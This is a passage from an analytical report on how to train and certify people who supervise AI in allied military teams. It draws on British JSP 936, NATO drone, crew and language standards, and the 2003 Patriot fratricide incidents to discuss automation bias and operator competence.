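The National Academies' committee granted that such arguments had merit, and that the AI of 2022 fell well short of being an effective teammate. It kept the word "team" because of the questions it prompts. A designer who thinks of the software as a tool will ask whether the planner can read the screen. Thinking of the planner and the software as a team should also lead the designer to ask who tells whom when the plan changes, and who takes over when the other is overloaded. The committee cites research suggesting that such coordination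 becomes more necessary as machines become more capable.

The committee also rejected the idea that every member of a military team must be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with trained search dogs and drones. A dog can be important to such a team without searching the way a person would. In the committee's view, calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in ability, responsibility or authority.

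The comparison with dogs works better for drones than for chatbots. A handler is unlikely to think that a dog has understood the commander's intentions, but a user might think so of a chatbot that can write several fluent pages about them. Both sides want people to stay in charge, but they disagree about how the word "teammate" affects the people who design and use the machine. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving two groups of planners the same software, introducing it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and counting how many planted errors each group caught.

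A standard could call the arrangement a team without calling the software a teammate. That would keep the emphasis on coordination, and the standard could state separately who is responsible. British policy already describes humans as "unique moral agents" who remain responsible for how the forces use AI. The ministry uses looser language about the policy's own drafting, crediting "an AI/Human partnership" with helping to produce the cover page and foreword, and adding that humans alone wrote the rest.

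### What British policy requires of operators

The British policy, JSP 936, applies to defence staff who develop or use systems that contain AI, whether in combat or in an office. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible. Some of the duties concerning operators are compulsory, and others are recommended.

The main compulsory duty is to give all staff appropriate training and supervision until they are competent enough. A unit without enough competence of its own must bring in outside organisations to supervise and develop its people. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations also has a nominated person responsible for making sure that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced.

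Much of the more specific guidance is only recommended. Course planners should consider users' need to understand how the system behaves, how well it performs and what its limits are, and to calibrate their trust in it under different conditions. If the AI gives an operator advice, the project should identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. If the AI supports an important or risky decision, a relevant expert should do additional checks on its output. For the river crossing, this might mean giving the planner a second source for the bridge's weight limit and having an engineer review the plan.

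The ministry also calls it "essential" that training covers a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones that put the team under stress and make it fall back on other ways of working. This is probably the policy's most useful sentence for course designers, but it contains neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear how binding it is.

The policy does not set a pass mark for operators. The terms "appropriate", "suitably qualified" and "sufficient" leave others to decide the level, and the ministry acknowledges that when it published the policy it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. It says most of the roles already exist and may need reassessing once AI is involved. It recommends that organisations analyse every role for the competence it requires, so a unit could set its own mark. One planning school could require students to find nine out of ten planted errors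 and another only six, and both would comply.

The ministry is stricter about machines. Projects must set performance targets for their AI components and show that the components meet them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces a person, the project must also consider whether the old target is still acceptable. For example, the ministry says AI route planning should have no greater risk of failure than human route planning did.

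Suppose human planners used to send four convoys in every hundred down an unusable road. The software that replaces them would have to do at least as well. If it also produces four bad routes in a hundred, one operator might catch three of them and another none, even if both have the same training record. The policy uses past human performance as the baseline for the software but gives no comparable figure for the operator who checks it.

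The policy treats the team as a unit in one situation. When people and an AI system train together and learn from each other's behaviour, someone must provide assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. This is close to certifying a team, but the policy does not set out how to do it.

The policy also covers AI from other countries. Before British forces use it, a senior official responsible for AI must be satisfied that the AI and its data meet British policy. The official should also check, as far as possible, that allies will use British AI in line with that policy. These provisions cover the technology, its data and its use, but do not require anyone to check how well an ally has trained its operators. A British commander could therefore accept an ally's software after a formal review, then receive its output from a crew whose training nobody in Britain has checked.

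The current text dates from November 2024 and appears to be still in force. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. In a report on its work in 2025, the ministry called the policy the principal framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. When it issued the policy, however, it described the requirements as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Units that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

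*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, after a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The ministry's policy requires documents produced with AI to be labelled but does not require a central register, so this practice does not necessarily breach it. However, the practice depends heavily on the competence of the staff who do the checking, which the ministry has not defined.

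### American and NATO wording

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the National Academies' summary, the 2012 version required that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People had to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they did not have to control it at every moment. The directive also required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, and it required the Pentagon to provide adequate training.

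That version set no measure of what was adequate, and the Pentagon issued a new one in 2023. The directive is about weapons, which also makes its scope a problem for any common standard on teams. A chatbot that drafts a plan for a river crossing is not a weapon, though people may die if the plan is bad. The National Academies' committee noted that the use of force may follow from many kinds of AI action and recommendation, and concluded that people need to understand and control AI systems well beyond the weapon itself.

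The British ministry says its principles align closely with NATO's principles of responsible use, which are too general to test an operator against. In 2024 the ministry reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. This standard would do little to show whether operators are competent unless the board also included tests of the people who use the systems. NATO does have a specific training standard for drone crews.

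Boardman and Butcher, researchers in a NATO working group, came closer to something testable. According to the National Academies, they listed five things a person needs to have meaningful control over an AI system: freedom to choose, the ability to influence what the system does, enough time to step in, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave and how its surroundings will affect it.

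Examiners could test the last two by showing the planner a map and a set of reports, then asking her what the software will recommend and where it is likely to be wrong. The other three depend mostly on how the system and the headquarters work. If the commander wants an answer in two minutes and a proper check takes ten, the planner does not have meaningful control, however well she was trained.

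An operator can also lose the freedom to choose without anyone noticing. The British concept note warns that AI may filter information so that only one decision looks rational, leaving the operator with the illusion of having made it. The software might give the planner three courses of action, two of them obviously flawed. She would choose the third, and the record would show that a human had decided. Examiners who looked only at her final choice would miss the problem, so they would also have to check whether she could find a reasonable option that the software had left out.

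The British note suggests limiting what each person can do with a machine, which is another way to connect competence with control. In its example, someone keeping watch in an operations room should not be able to fly a complex aircraft at the push of a button. With permission, though, that person could briefly take over the aircraft's camera to show the pilot a target. Planning software could work the same way. Anyone in the headquarters might ask it questions, but only people certified through a test could let it change the plan. Allies would still have to agree on the test.

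### What soldiers should still be able to do without AI

Dorothy Reid, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, asks what soldiers must be able to do when AI is wrong, unavailable or not good enough. She wants the US Army to draw a "competence line" that sorts its work into tasks for machines, tasks for people and machines together, and tasks that soldiers must still be able to do without a machine. Commanders would train and assess their soldiers accordingly. In her view, leaders now need to know whether their soldiers understand the tasks, assumptions and decisions that the AI handles, as well as whether a unit uses AI.

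The British Ministry of Defence had already written in 2018 that the armed forces must consider how to automate their processes while still understanding them. Reid adds that commanders must decide explicitly, task by task, which skills are essential, and test the result. This improves on a general appeal to maintain skills, because commanders who have to list the essential skills also have to admit which ones the unit can lose.

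There are two reasons to keep a skill, and they call for different amounts of training. One is to carry on when the machine stops working. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues this from the example of the M16 rifle, which American soldiers received with little training and no cleaning kits. Rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers lost trust in them. It concludes that soldiers must understand a new technology's weaknesses, and that leaders need training in what to do when it fails.

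The other reason is to notice when the machine is still working but has made a mistake. Stenson, in *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force*, describes a case in which AI wrote a question for a test on US Army doctrine and based it on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the subject, and someone with less knowledge would have found the question plausible. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates a difficulty with having people review AI output. The junior staff who have the most to gain from the help are also the least likely to know when it is wrong.

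In the river crossing, the two reasons lead to different courses. Suppose 120 vehicles have to cross one bridge, with one starting every two minutes. That takes four hours. If the software's plan allows two hours, a planner who knows the method can find the mistake in a minute, and she might then discover that the plan was based on two bridges. Writing the whole movement timetable by hand, with every unit's route and departure time, could take her most of the night, and she would need regular practice to do it well.

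An army may reasonably want every planner to be able to check the timetable but only a few to be able to write one from scratch, because training time is limited and planners also need to learn how the software fails. The case for keeping the full manual skill is strongest where an enemy is likely to cut the network and the work cannot wait until it comes back. It is weaker for a task such as formatting a briefing, which a staff can do badly for a day without much harm.

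The two skills would also need different tests. Examiners can test the fallback skill by switching the software off during an exercise. To test whether planners can spot mistakes, they have to leave it on and plant an error in its output. A planner could pass either test and fail the other. Someone who writes excellent timetables by hand may still accept a bad one from a machine, just as the experienced pilots trusted a false fire warning and shut down a healthy engine.

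Reid writes for one army and leaves commanders to decide which tasks planners should hand over to software. If each ally decided this separately, their planners would keep different skills. An American planner whose unit used software to write its timetables might be working in a British headquarters when the network failed. Her British colleagues would need to know beforehand that she could check a timetable but not write one.

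## NATO's existing standards for drones, drone crews and language skills

An officer can already use NATO standards to find out some of what an ally's machines and people can do. STANAG 4586 sets out how drones and their control stations exchange data. STANAG 4670 covers the training of drone crews, and STANAG 6001 provides a scale for grading how well a person listens, speaks, reads and writes in a foreign language. The history of these standards gives a rough idea of how long one for human-machine teams might take and which parts allies would find hard.

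### Connecting drones to control stations

STANAG 4586 defines a common interface between drones and their control stations. The core of each station sends and receives standard messages, and a module for each type of drone translates them into whatever that aircraft uses. If allies have five types of station and eight types of drone, engineers adapt each type once, which is 13 jobs, instead of making up to 40 pairings work separately. Another interface connects the station to allied command systems, and the standard also covers what the station must provide to its operator.

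The standard defines five levels of interoperability. Suppose a Danish unit wants to use a Spanish drone:

1. The Danes receive the drone's images indirectly, for example through a Spanish headquarters.
2. They receive the images directly from the drone.
3. They also control its payload, for example by pointing the camera, while the Spanish crew flies the aircraft.
4. They fly the drone themselves, but the Spanish crew launches and recovers it.
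5. They also launch and recover it.

Countries agree to implement STANAG 4586 "in whole or in part", depending on the level of interoperability they want. A commander told that a Danish station complies with the standard still has to ask whether the Danes can fly the drone or only watch its video.

NATO acknowledges in the third edition that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The standard does not cover how proficient aircraft or sensor operators must be, or the concept of operations that allies need. From level 3 upwards, NATO assumes that allies have already arranged for someone outside the drone's own unit to control it. A Danish operator could have a station that passes every technical test and still not know how a particular drone behaves when it loses its radio link.

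NATO announced in September 2002 that member countries had begun ratifying the standard. A catalogue of NATO standards on the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's website, with entries up to February 2026, lists the fourth edition, from April 2017, as current. It comes with separate guides to implementing the interface and testing whether equipment conforms to it.

### Training drone crews

The allies took longer to agree on how to train drone crews. NATO's *Recommended Guidance for the Training of Designated Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator (DUO)* (2009), the first edition of STANAG 4670, came out more than six years after countries began ratifying the interface standard. It replaced a document dated October 2006, so the last stage of agreement alone took two and a half years.

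The 2009 edition rates each skill on three scales. One covers knowledge of a subject, from identifying basic facts to evaluating conditions and making proper decisions. Another covers knowledge of a task, from naming its parts to predicting and resolving problems. The last covers performance, from needing help with most of the task to doing it quickly and being able to teach it. The skills include planning fuel, reading the weather, communicating, navigating and handling emergencies.

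The standard recommends the third of four levels on every scale for most skills in flight preparation, basic flying and instrument flying. At this level, the operator can analyse the subject, knows why each step is necessary, and can do the whole task with only a spot check afterwards. Predicting and resolving problems belongs to the fourth level of task knowledge, so the standard does not generally expect it. The third level may be too low for someone working with AI, because Boardman and Butcher made predicting a system's behaviour a condition of meaningful control.

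NATO considered automation. In its example, an operator changes a drone's heading by hand in one system, but in a more autonomous one, the operator enters a new flight plan, watches the displays, works out what the aircraft is doing and steps in if necessary. This second role is close to that of a planner who supervises software. The standard also requires that training take into account crew resource management, a set of techniques for communicating and working together safely.

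The allies found it difficult to set one requirement for everybody. Testing manual flying makes no sense if the operator can control the drone only with a keyboard and mouse. Training also costs money, and a soldier who flies a small drone a few hundred feet up does not need the training of someone who flies one between continents. NATO therefore let countries adapt the guidelines to the type of drone and its mission.

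Each country's military services certify its operators through oral or written examinations and flight checks. Countries agree to recognise one another's qualifications for a specific type of drone if the training followed the guidelines. But countries may adapt those guidelines, so two operators with equally valid certificates may have taken rather different courses.

NATO made the standard firmer over time. When it issued *STANAG-4670 (ED-3), Standardization Agreement* (2014), it expected trainers to add the new material "as appropriate" and foresaw no changes to equipment or personnel. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, shows that the title of the accompanying publication changed from "guidance" in 2016 to "minimum training requirements" in 2019. By then, NATO's *ATP-3.3.8.1* (2019) had separate parts for basic qualifications and for missions with other services or allies.

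The current version is the sixth edition of STANAG 4670, with edition C of ATP-3.3.8.1, both from September 2025. Haider (2024), in *Introducing NATO's New UAS Training Methodology*, described the draft, which sorts operations into three categories:

- **Open** covers low-risk flights with small drones, usually within sight and below 400 feet. Operators learn the basics of weather, safety, navigation and air law.
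- **Specific** covers moderate risk, such as flights beyond the operator's sight or over more populated areas. Operators also learn mission planning and how to recover a drone after a communication failure.
- **Certified** covers the highest risk, such as long-range flights by large drones in controlled airspace. The training is comparable to that of pilots in crewed aircraft.

Planners score the drone's weight, the airspace, whether the operator can see the aircraft, and what it carries. The total score determines the category, although some features set a minimum category. For example, a drone armed with a releasable payload of more than one kilogram must be in at least the Specific category. The same soldier may therefore need more training to fly the same drone over a town than over an empty field.

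Allies could treat AI similarly. A planner who uses a chatbot to format a briefing would need little training, while one who lets it change where a unit crosses a river would need much more. Weight and altitude are easy to measure, but for AI the allies would have to agree on factors that are harder to measure, such as how much time the operator has to check the output, whether a second source exists, and what happens if nobody catches a mistake.

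NATO and the EU differ even on the meaning of "operator". Haider points out that NATO uses the word for the person controlling the drone, while the EU uses it for the organisation that owns or rents the drone. A contract requiring "a certified operator" could therefore apply to a sergeant under NATO's definition and to her whole organisation under the EU's.

### Grading language skills

Drone operators also need competent aeronautical English, according to the 2009 guidance. NATO has a separate standard for general language ability, STANAG 6001. According to *English Language Proficiency Assessment in the Military* (2019), the alliance set up a language bureau in 1966 because poor language skills were the biggest obstacle to interoperability. The bureau wrote the first draft of the standard between 1973 and 1975.

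The current NATO scale, published in *Language Proficiency Levels* (2016), has six levels: no proficiency (0), survival (1), functional (2), professional (3), expert (4) and highly articulate native (5). Examiners can add a plus to any of the first five if someone is well above that level but does not consistently reach the next. A person's profile has one digit for each skill, in a fixed order. Someone with a profile of 3321 is at level 3 in listening and speaking, level 2 in reading and level 1 in writing.

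At level 2, a speaker can state facts and give straightforward instructions. At level 3, a speaker can also justify decisions, answer objections and respond to challenges. An officer at level 2 could therefore tell a foreign colonel that a bridge is down, but would probably need level 3 to persuade the colonel that the software's plan is wrong.

NATO's language scale does not depend on any machine or course. It defines proficiency as "unrehearsed, general language communication ability", so a candidate should not be able to pass by memorising answers. NATO states the level each international staff post requires instead of setting a single pass mark, and a post that involves negotiating can require a higher level than one that involves filling in forms. British policy on AI requires training but has no such scale for it.

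Allies still have to decide what language level each job needs. *Capacity Language Building in NATO*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, draws on a 2006 Romanian report that compared the levels required of deployable forces with the levels soldiers needed in their experience. Armies would have to make the same kind of comparison for AI skills, or they might demand a high grade for a job that does not need it.

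Countries run their own language tests. Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service's *NATO STANAG 6001* examinations cover levels 1 to 3, and candidates can take each skill separately. The British Defence Academy's *NATO STANAG 6001 English Language Assessment* takes two days and covers levels 1 to 4. In Denmark, certificates expire, and holders must normally retake the test unless they can document a suitable posting in an English-speaking workplace, according to Forsvarsakademiet's *Sprogtest iht ATrainP-5*. A level 3 therefore comes from a different examination in each country, and its value depends on how consistently examiners apply NATO's descriptions.

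AI has also begun to affect this standard. Rázusová and Daňo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence In The English Language Education For Tomorrow's Officers*, warn that cadets who prepare with AI may appear to write or argue at a higher level than they can sustain alone. Rázusová and Daňo support using AI for practice and feedback, but want cadets to learn to check its output and eventually work without it. A test of unrehearsed ability should expose the difference if examiners prevent cadets from using AI during it.

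### How far countries adopted them

| Standard | Beginning | Current edition, as of February 2026 | What countries decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586, drone control | Ratification began in 2002 | Fourth, April 2017 | Which level of interoperability to reach |
| STANAG 4670, drone crews | Draft in 2006, first edition in 2009 | Sixth, September 2025 | Courses, examinations and certificates |
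| STANAG 6001, language | First draft in 1973–75 | Fifth, December 2014 | Tests and internal standards |

The Ukrainian ministry's catalogue does not show how many countries have ratified each standard. NATO keeps those details in its own database. Even a full count would reveal little about drone control, because a country may have implemented the standard whether it can land an ally's drone or only receive video.

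There is more evidence about the standards for language skills and drone crews. Hungary, Britain and Denmark test people on the language scale, and the reservations that NATO prints with it are narrow. Belgium does not use the plus levels in its certificates, Canada applies the standard only to staff involved in NATO affairs, and Italy will not comply for international posts that require level 5. None of these reservations stops an ally from understanding a Belgian, Canadian or Italian profile. On drone crews, Haider wrote in 2024 that inconsistent national training had left a "patchwork of skills and knowledge". The first edition of the crew standard was by then 15 years old, so it had not been enough to make national training consistent.

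A NATO presentation (2020) shows how the alliance tracks such problems in communications and intelligence standards. Its charts group countries that plan to implement a standard but give no date with countries that have not replied. That seems fair, since a commander cannot rely on either. In *Ukraine War Exposing NATO Interoperability Gaps*, Carberry reports that Vice Admiral Guy Robinson of NATO's transformation command said the alliance had been clear enough in setting and communicating its standards. Aid to Ukraine nevertheless showed that allied systems worked together less well than expected.

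Britain is trying to turn existing standards into requirements for its own projects. Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, quotes the defence minister Al Carns as saying that the Defence Uncrewed Design Authority has mapped all the British and NATO standards that apply to uncrewed systems. The authority is drafting recommendations on which to enforce in all future development. It also leads the British delegation to NATO's groups on uncrewed systems, so officials who find a gap in the standards can propose a change to the alliance.

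Carns described the mapping as a way to control how Britain develops its systems, and did not say whether it would change operator training. The government has also funded SAPIENT, a common architecture that connects autonomous sensors to the devices that act on what they detect. Forces used SAPIENT to help protect the NATO summit in The Hague. A newer NATO group on defence against small drones is working on training programmes and a shared vocabulary as well as equipment. This may help it avoid the gap of several years that came between the first drone interface and the first crew standard.

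### When an update changes the machine

The drone interface and the language scale have lasted partly because the things they describe change slowly. In NATO's *Table of Language Proficiency Levels*, from the second edition of STANAG 6001, level 1 covered food, lodging, travel and simple directions. The level has since been renamed from "elementary" to "survival", but it still covers much the same topics.

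NATO has revised the drone crew standard more often, about once every three years. Haider reported in November 2024 that the specialist group on drones had endorsed the draft, and NATO issued it ten months later, after further reviews.

Faster reviews alone would not be enough for AI, because an update can change what the machine does without changing the interface. Suppose the Danish operator tells the Spanish drone to fly to a village. Before an update, it flies straight there. After the update, it flies around a hill to avoid radar. The drone still accepts the same message and passes the same interface test, but it arrives four minutes late, and the operator may think it has malfunctioned.

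Certificates for people have a similar weakness, because a software update can make them out of date. Suppose an examiner plants ten errors typical of the March version of a planning program, and an operator catches nine. A June update stops the program from confusing bridge weights, an error she was good at spotting, but the program now sometimes omits a usable crossing site, an error she has never had to look for. She might catch only four of ten such omissions. Her ability has not declined, but her March result no longer shows how well she can supervise the software. An officer's English test result would not have this problem, because English barely changes in three months.

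Each drone qualification applies to a specific type of aircraft, so allies could partly solve this problem by treating a major update as a new type and requiring operators to requalify. They would need to decide which updates count, perhaps by running the old and new versions on the same planning problems and setting a limit on how far the answers may differ. If the limit were too low, operators would spend much of their time taking examinations, while a limit that was too high could let them use an effectively different machine without requalifying.

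Denmark's exception for people who have worked in English would be riskier if applied to AI skills. Working in a language every day is reasonable evidence that someone still speaks it, but an operator who uses a planning program every day may only have become used to accepting its plans.

The language standard is a better model for skills that still apply after a system is updated, such as checking a figure against a second source or explaining a doubt to a superior. NATO could describe several levels of these skills and let each headquarters choose the level for a post. But language teachers know from long experience what learners find easy and hard, and so what belongs at level 1 or level 3. For operators of AI, somebody would first have to find out whether people who notice a missing option also reliably spot a wrong number. If they don't, a single grade would be misleading, and operators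 would need a separate digit for each skill, as language students have.

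## The Patriot missile shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, qualified US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But the crews' job was similar to that of many people who now work with AI. The software classified what the radar had detected and recommended or carried out an attack, and the crew had to notice when it was wrong.

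Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the army's research into why its crews failed to prevent the shootdowns.

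### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British board of inquiry's findings. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and its navigator was Flight Lieutenant David Williams, according to the ministry's *Operations in Iraq*. They had just begun their descent and were at nearly 18,000 feet.

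A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

The battery then checked the object with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal with a code, but received no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission.

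The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board called the battery "autonomous", meaning it was working largely on its own, not that the missile system fired automatically.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the object met every criterion for one, so they fired. Main and Williams died instantly. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

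### The F/A-18

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one.

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted to check again before the system could fire, but they left the software in automatic mode. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready".

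He only wanted them to prepare, but the software was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the British account, a crew decided to fire at the Tornado. The Patriot system fired at the F/A-18 without anyone deciding to, partly because of the standby arrangement that was meant to prevent another accident. A US Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because both crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

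### The machine, the training, the procedures and the links between units

The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. The board listed several contributory factors without ranking them.

Some of the problems were technical. Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria based on the many types available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to reflect what Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

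The panel also considered the software a poor match for this war. Its designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, compared with nine real ones. More than half of its alarms would then have been false, even though it was right about 99.975 percent of friendly flights.

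According to the British board, training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or false alarms.

The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The planners who set the return route to Ali Al Salem had not considered where the Patriot batteries were and where they could shoot. Main and Williams could not use the procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF unless they knew that theirs had failed. The board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

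The links between units were weak as well. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted form of IFF called Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board thought that the battery's poor connection to headquarters might have made the codes harder to obtain, and that not having them made the accident more likely. But if the Tornado's power failure had disabled every IFF mode, the codes would have made no difference. A fuller picture of the airspace might have helped more, because the battery's crew could have recognised the Tornado as friendly without a reply from its IFF.

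The command arrangements followed standard allied doctrine but were complicated. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries. Liaison staff worked at both headquarters, but the board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

### Hawley's case for more expertise

In 2004 the head of the army's air-defence branch asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that alertness was only part of the problem, because crews also showed automation bias and lacked the expertise to question the software.

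Hawley thought the US Army had become complacent after using Patriot against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. It had then cut operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. The army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but a crew can be fully trained to a standard that is too low. An examiner who marked this crew on whether they noticed the symbol, checked the IFF, applied the rules of engagement and fired in time would have passed them on all four points, even though they shot down a friendly aircraft.

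For this reason, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, wanted standards for the whole job rather than for separate tasks. They also compared how long people trained before they could do the job:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
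| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| American en-route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American Patriot figures are estimates of how quickly someone could qualify, and more than half of the enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. The Israeli figure includes time working in a unit and a three-month general course for officers, so the difference in specialist training is smaller than it looks. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers had found the right length of training, and they had no data on whether crews who trained longer made fewer mistaken shots.

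They recommended that operators get years of deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases under an expert who explains what the operators did well or badly. They cited an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert takes at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. They also recommended that crews practise as teams.

Operators would also have to learn how reliable the machine was, and when and why it failed. The army would need to test the system until it failed and tell the crews what it found. A Patriot operator might learn, for example, to trust a ballistic missile warning more when several sensors agree on it than when two nearby radars could be interfering with each other.

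Hawley and colleagues warned against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the exercises. Crews might learn to recognise a descending Tornado but miss a different kind of error. Trainers would have to vary the surprises, so that operators learned to look for signs that something was wrong without rejecting every warning. Even with such training, they were not sure that operators could reliably judge when to trust the machine. By 2017 Hawley was more pessimistic, and wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system.

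Hawley had warned the army in 1992 about using automatic mode, so he had some stake in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. Later writers on Patriot also rely heavily on him. But the British board separately found that training had contributed to the loss of the Tornado, which makes his argument about training more convincing.

### Could a better crew have saved the Tornado?

Ding puts more of the blame on how the army bought its software. The army and Raytheon, the main contractor, fixed the requirements early and left most testing with users until the end, when major changes were difficult and expensive. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them with very little time and information.

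This is a strong objection to treating training as the main solution. No course could have repaired the Tornado's IFF or given the crew more time to observe the aircraft. But the crew only had to hold their fire until the object's path changed, which did not require identifying it. Ding also cites evidence that testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in operators' training. Knowing about the problem would have given the crew a reason to wait.

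Waiting also carried a risk, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people nearby. To choose sensibly, a crew needed to know how likely such a missile was in that war, and the training had not covered this. Hawley blamed decisions by designers and commanders as well as poor training, so his disagreement with Ding is mostly about which to fix first.

### The US Navy's Aegis system

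The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, on its warships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two to show how an organisation can influence its operators' reliance on a machine. Both systems can identify targets automatically and have a mode in which they fire unless a person intervenes.

The army and the navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The navy had several sailors help identify each object and warned them that parts of Aegis could fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the army as biased towards the system and the navy as biased towards the human.

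The navy's approach did not prevent a worse accident. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

The design of the display may have contributed. Ding quotes an engineer who had argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and calculate the change in their heads or on paper during a battle. Another possible explanation is that the software gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a navy aircraft that was landing, so anyone who asked about the old number got the wrong aircraft's altitude.

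The comparison shows that a preference for human judgement is not enough, but it does not show which service's approach is safer. That would require knowing how often each system's crews faced ambiguous targets. Some of the evidence for the navy's caution also comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident.

The manual's advice might not have saved the Tornado, either. Under the manual, a crew should send aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer IFF, but must assume it is an enemy if time is short. A navy crew with one minute to decide and no reply from the Tornado could have followed this advice and fired too.

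The navy spent more than ten years studying what had gone wrong on the Vincennes. According to Hawley and colleagues, its researchers concluded that Aegis operators needed to practise adapting to unclear situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley's team later made similar recommendations for Patriot, even though the Patriot crew had relied too much on its machine, while the Vincennes crew had misread accurate data.

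### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, but it could have been very harmful in a longer missile campaign. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

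The army later added a function called Weapon Safe. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it requires operators to consent to each engagement, which gives commanders the second look they had wanted without putting the launchers on standby. The army also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

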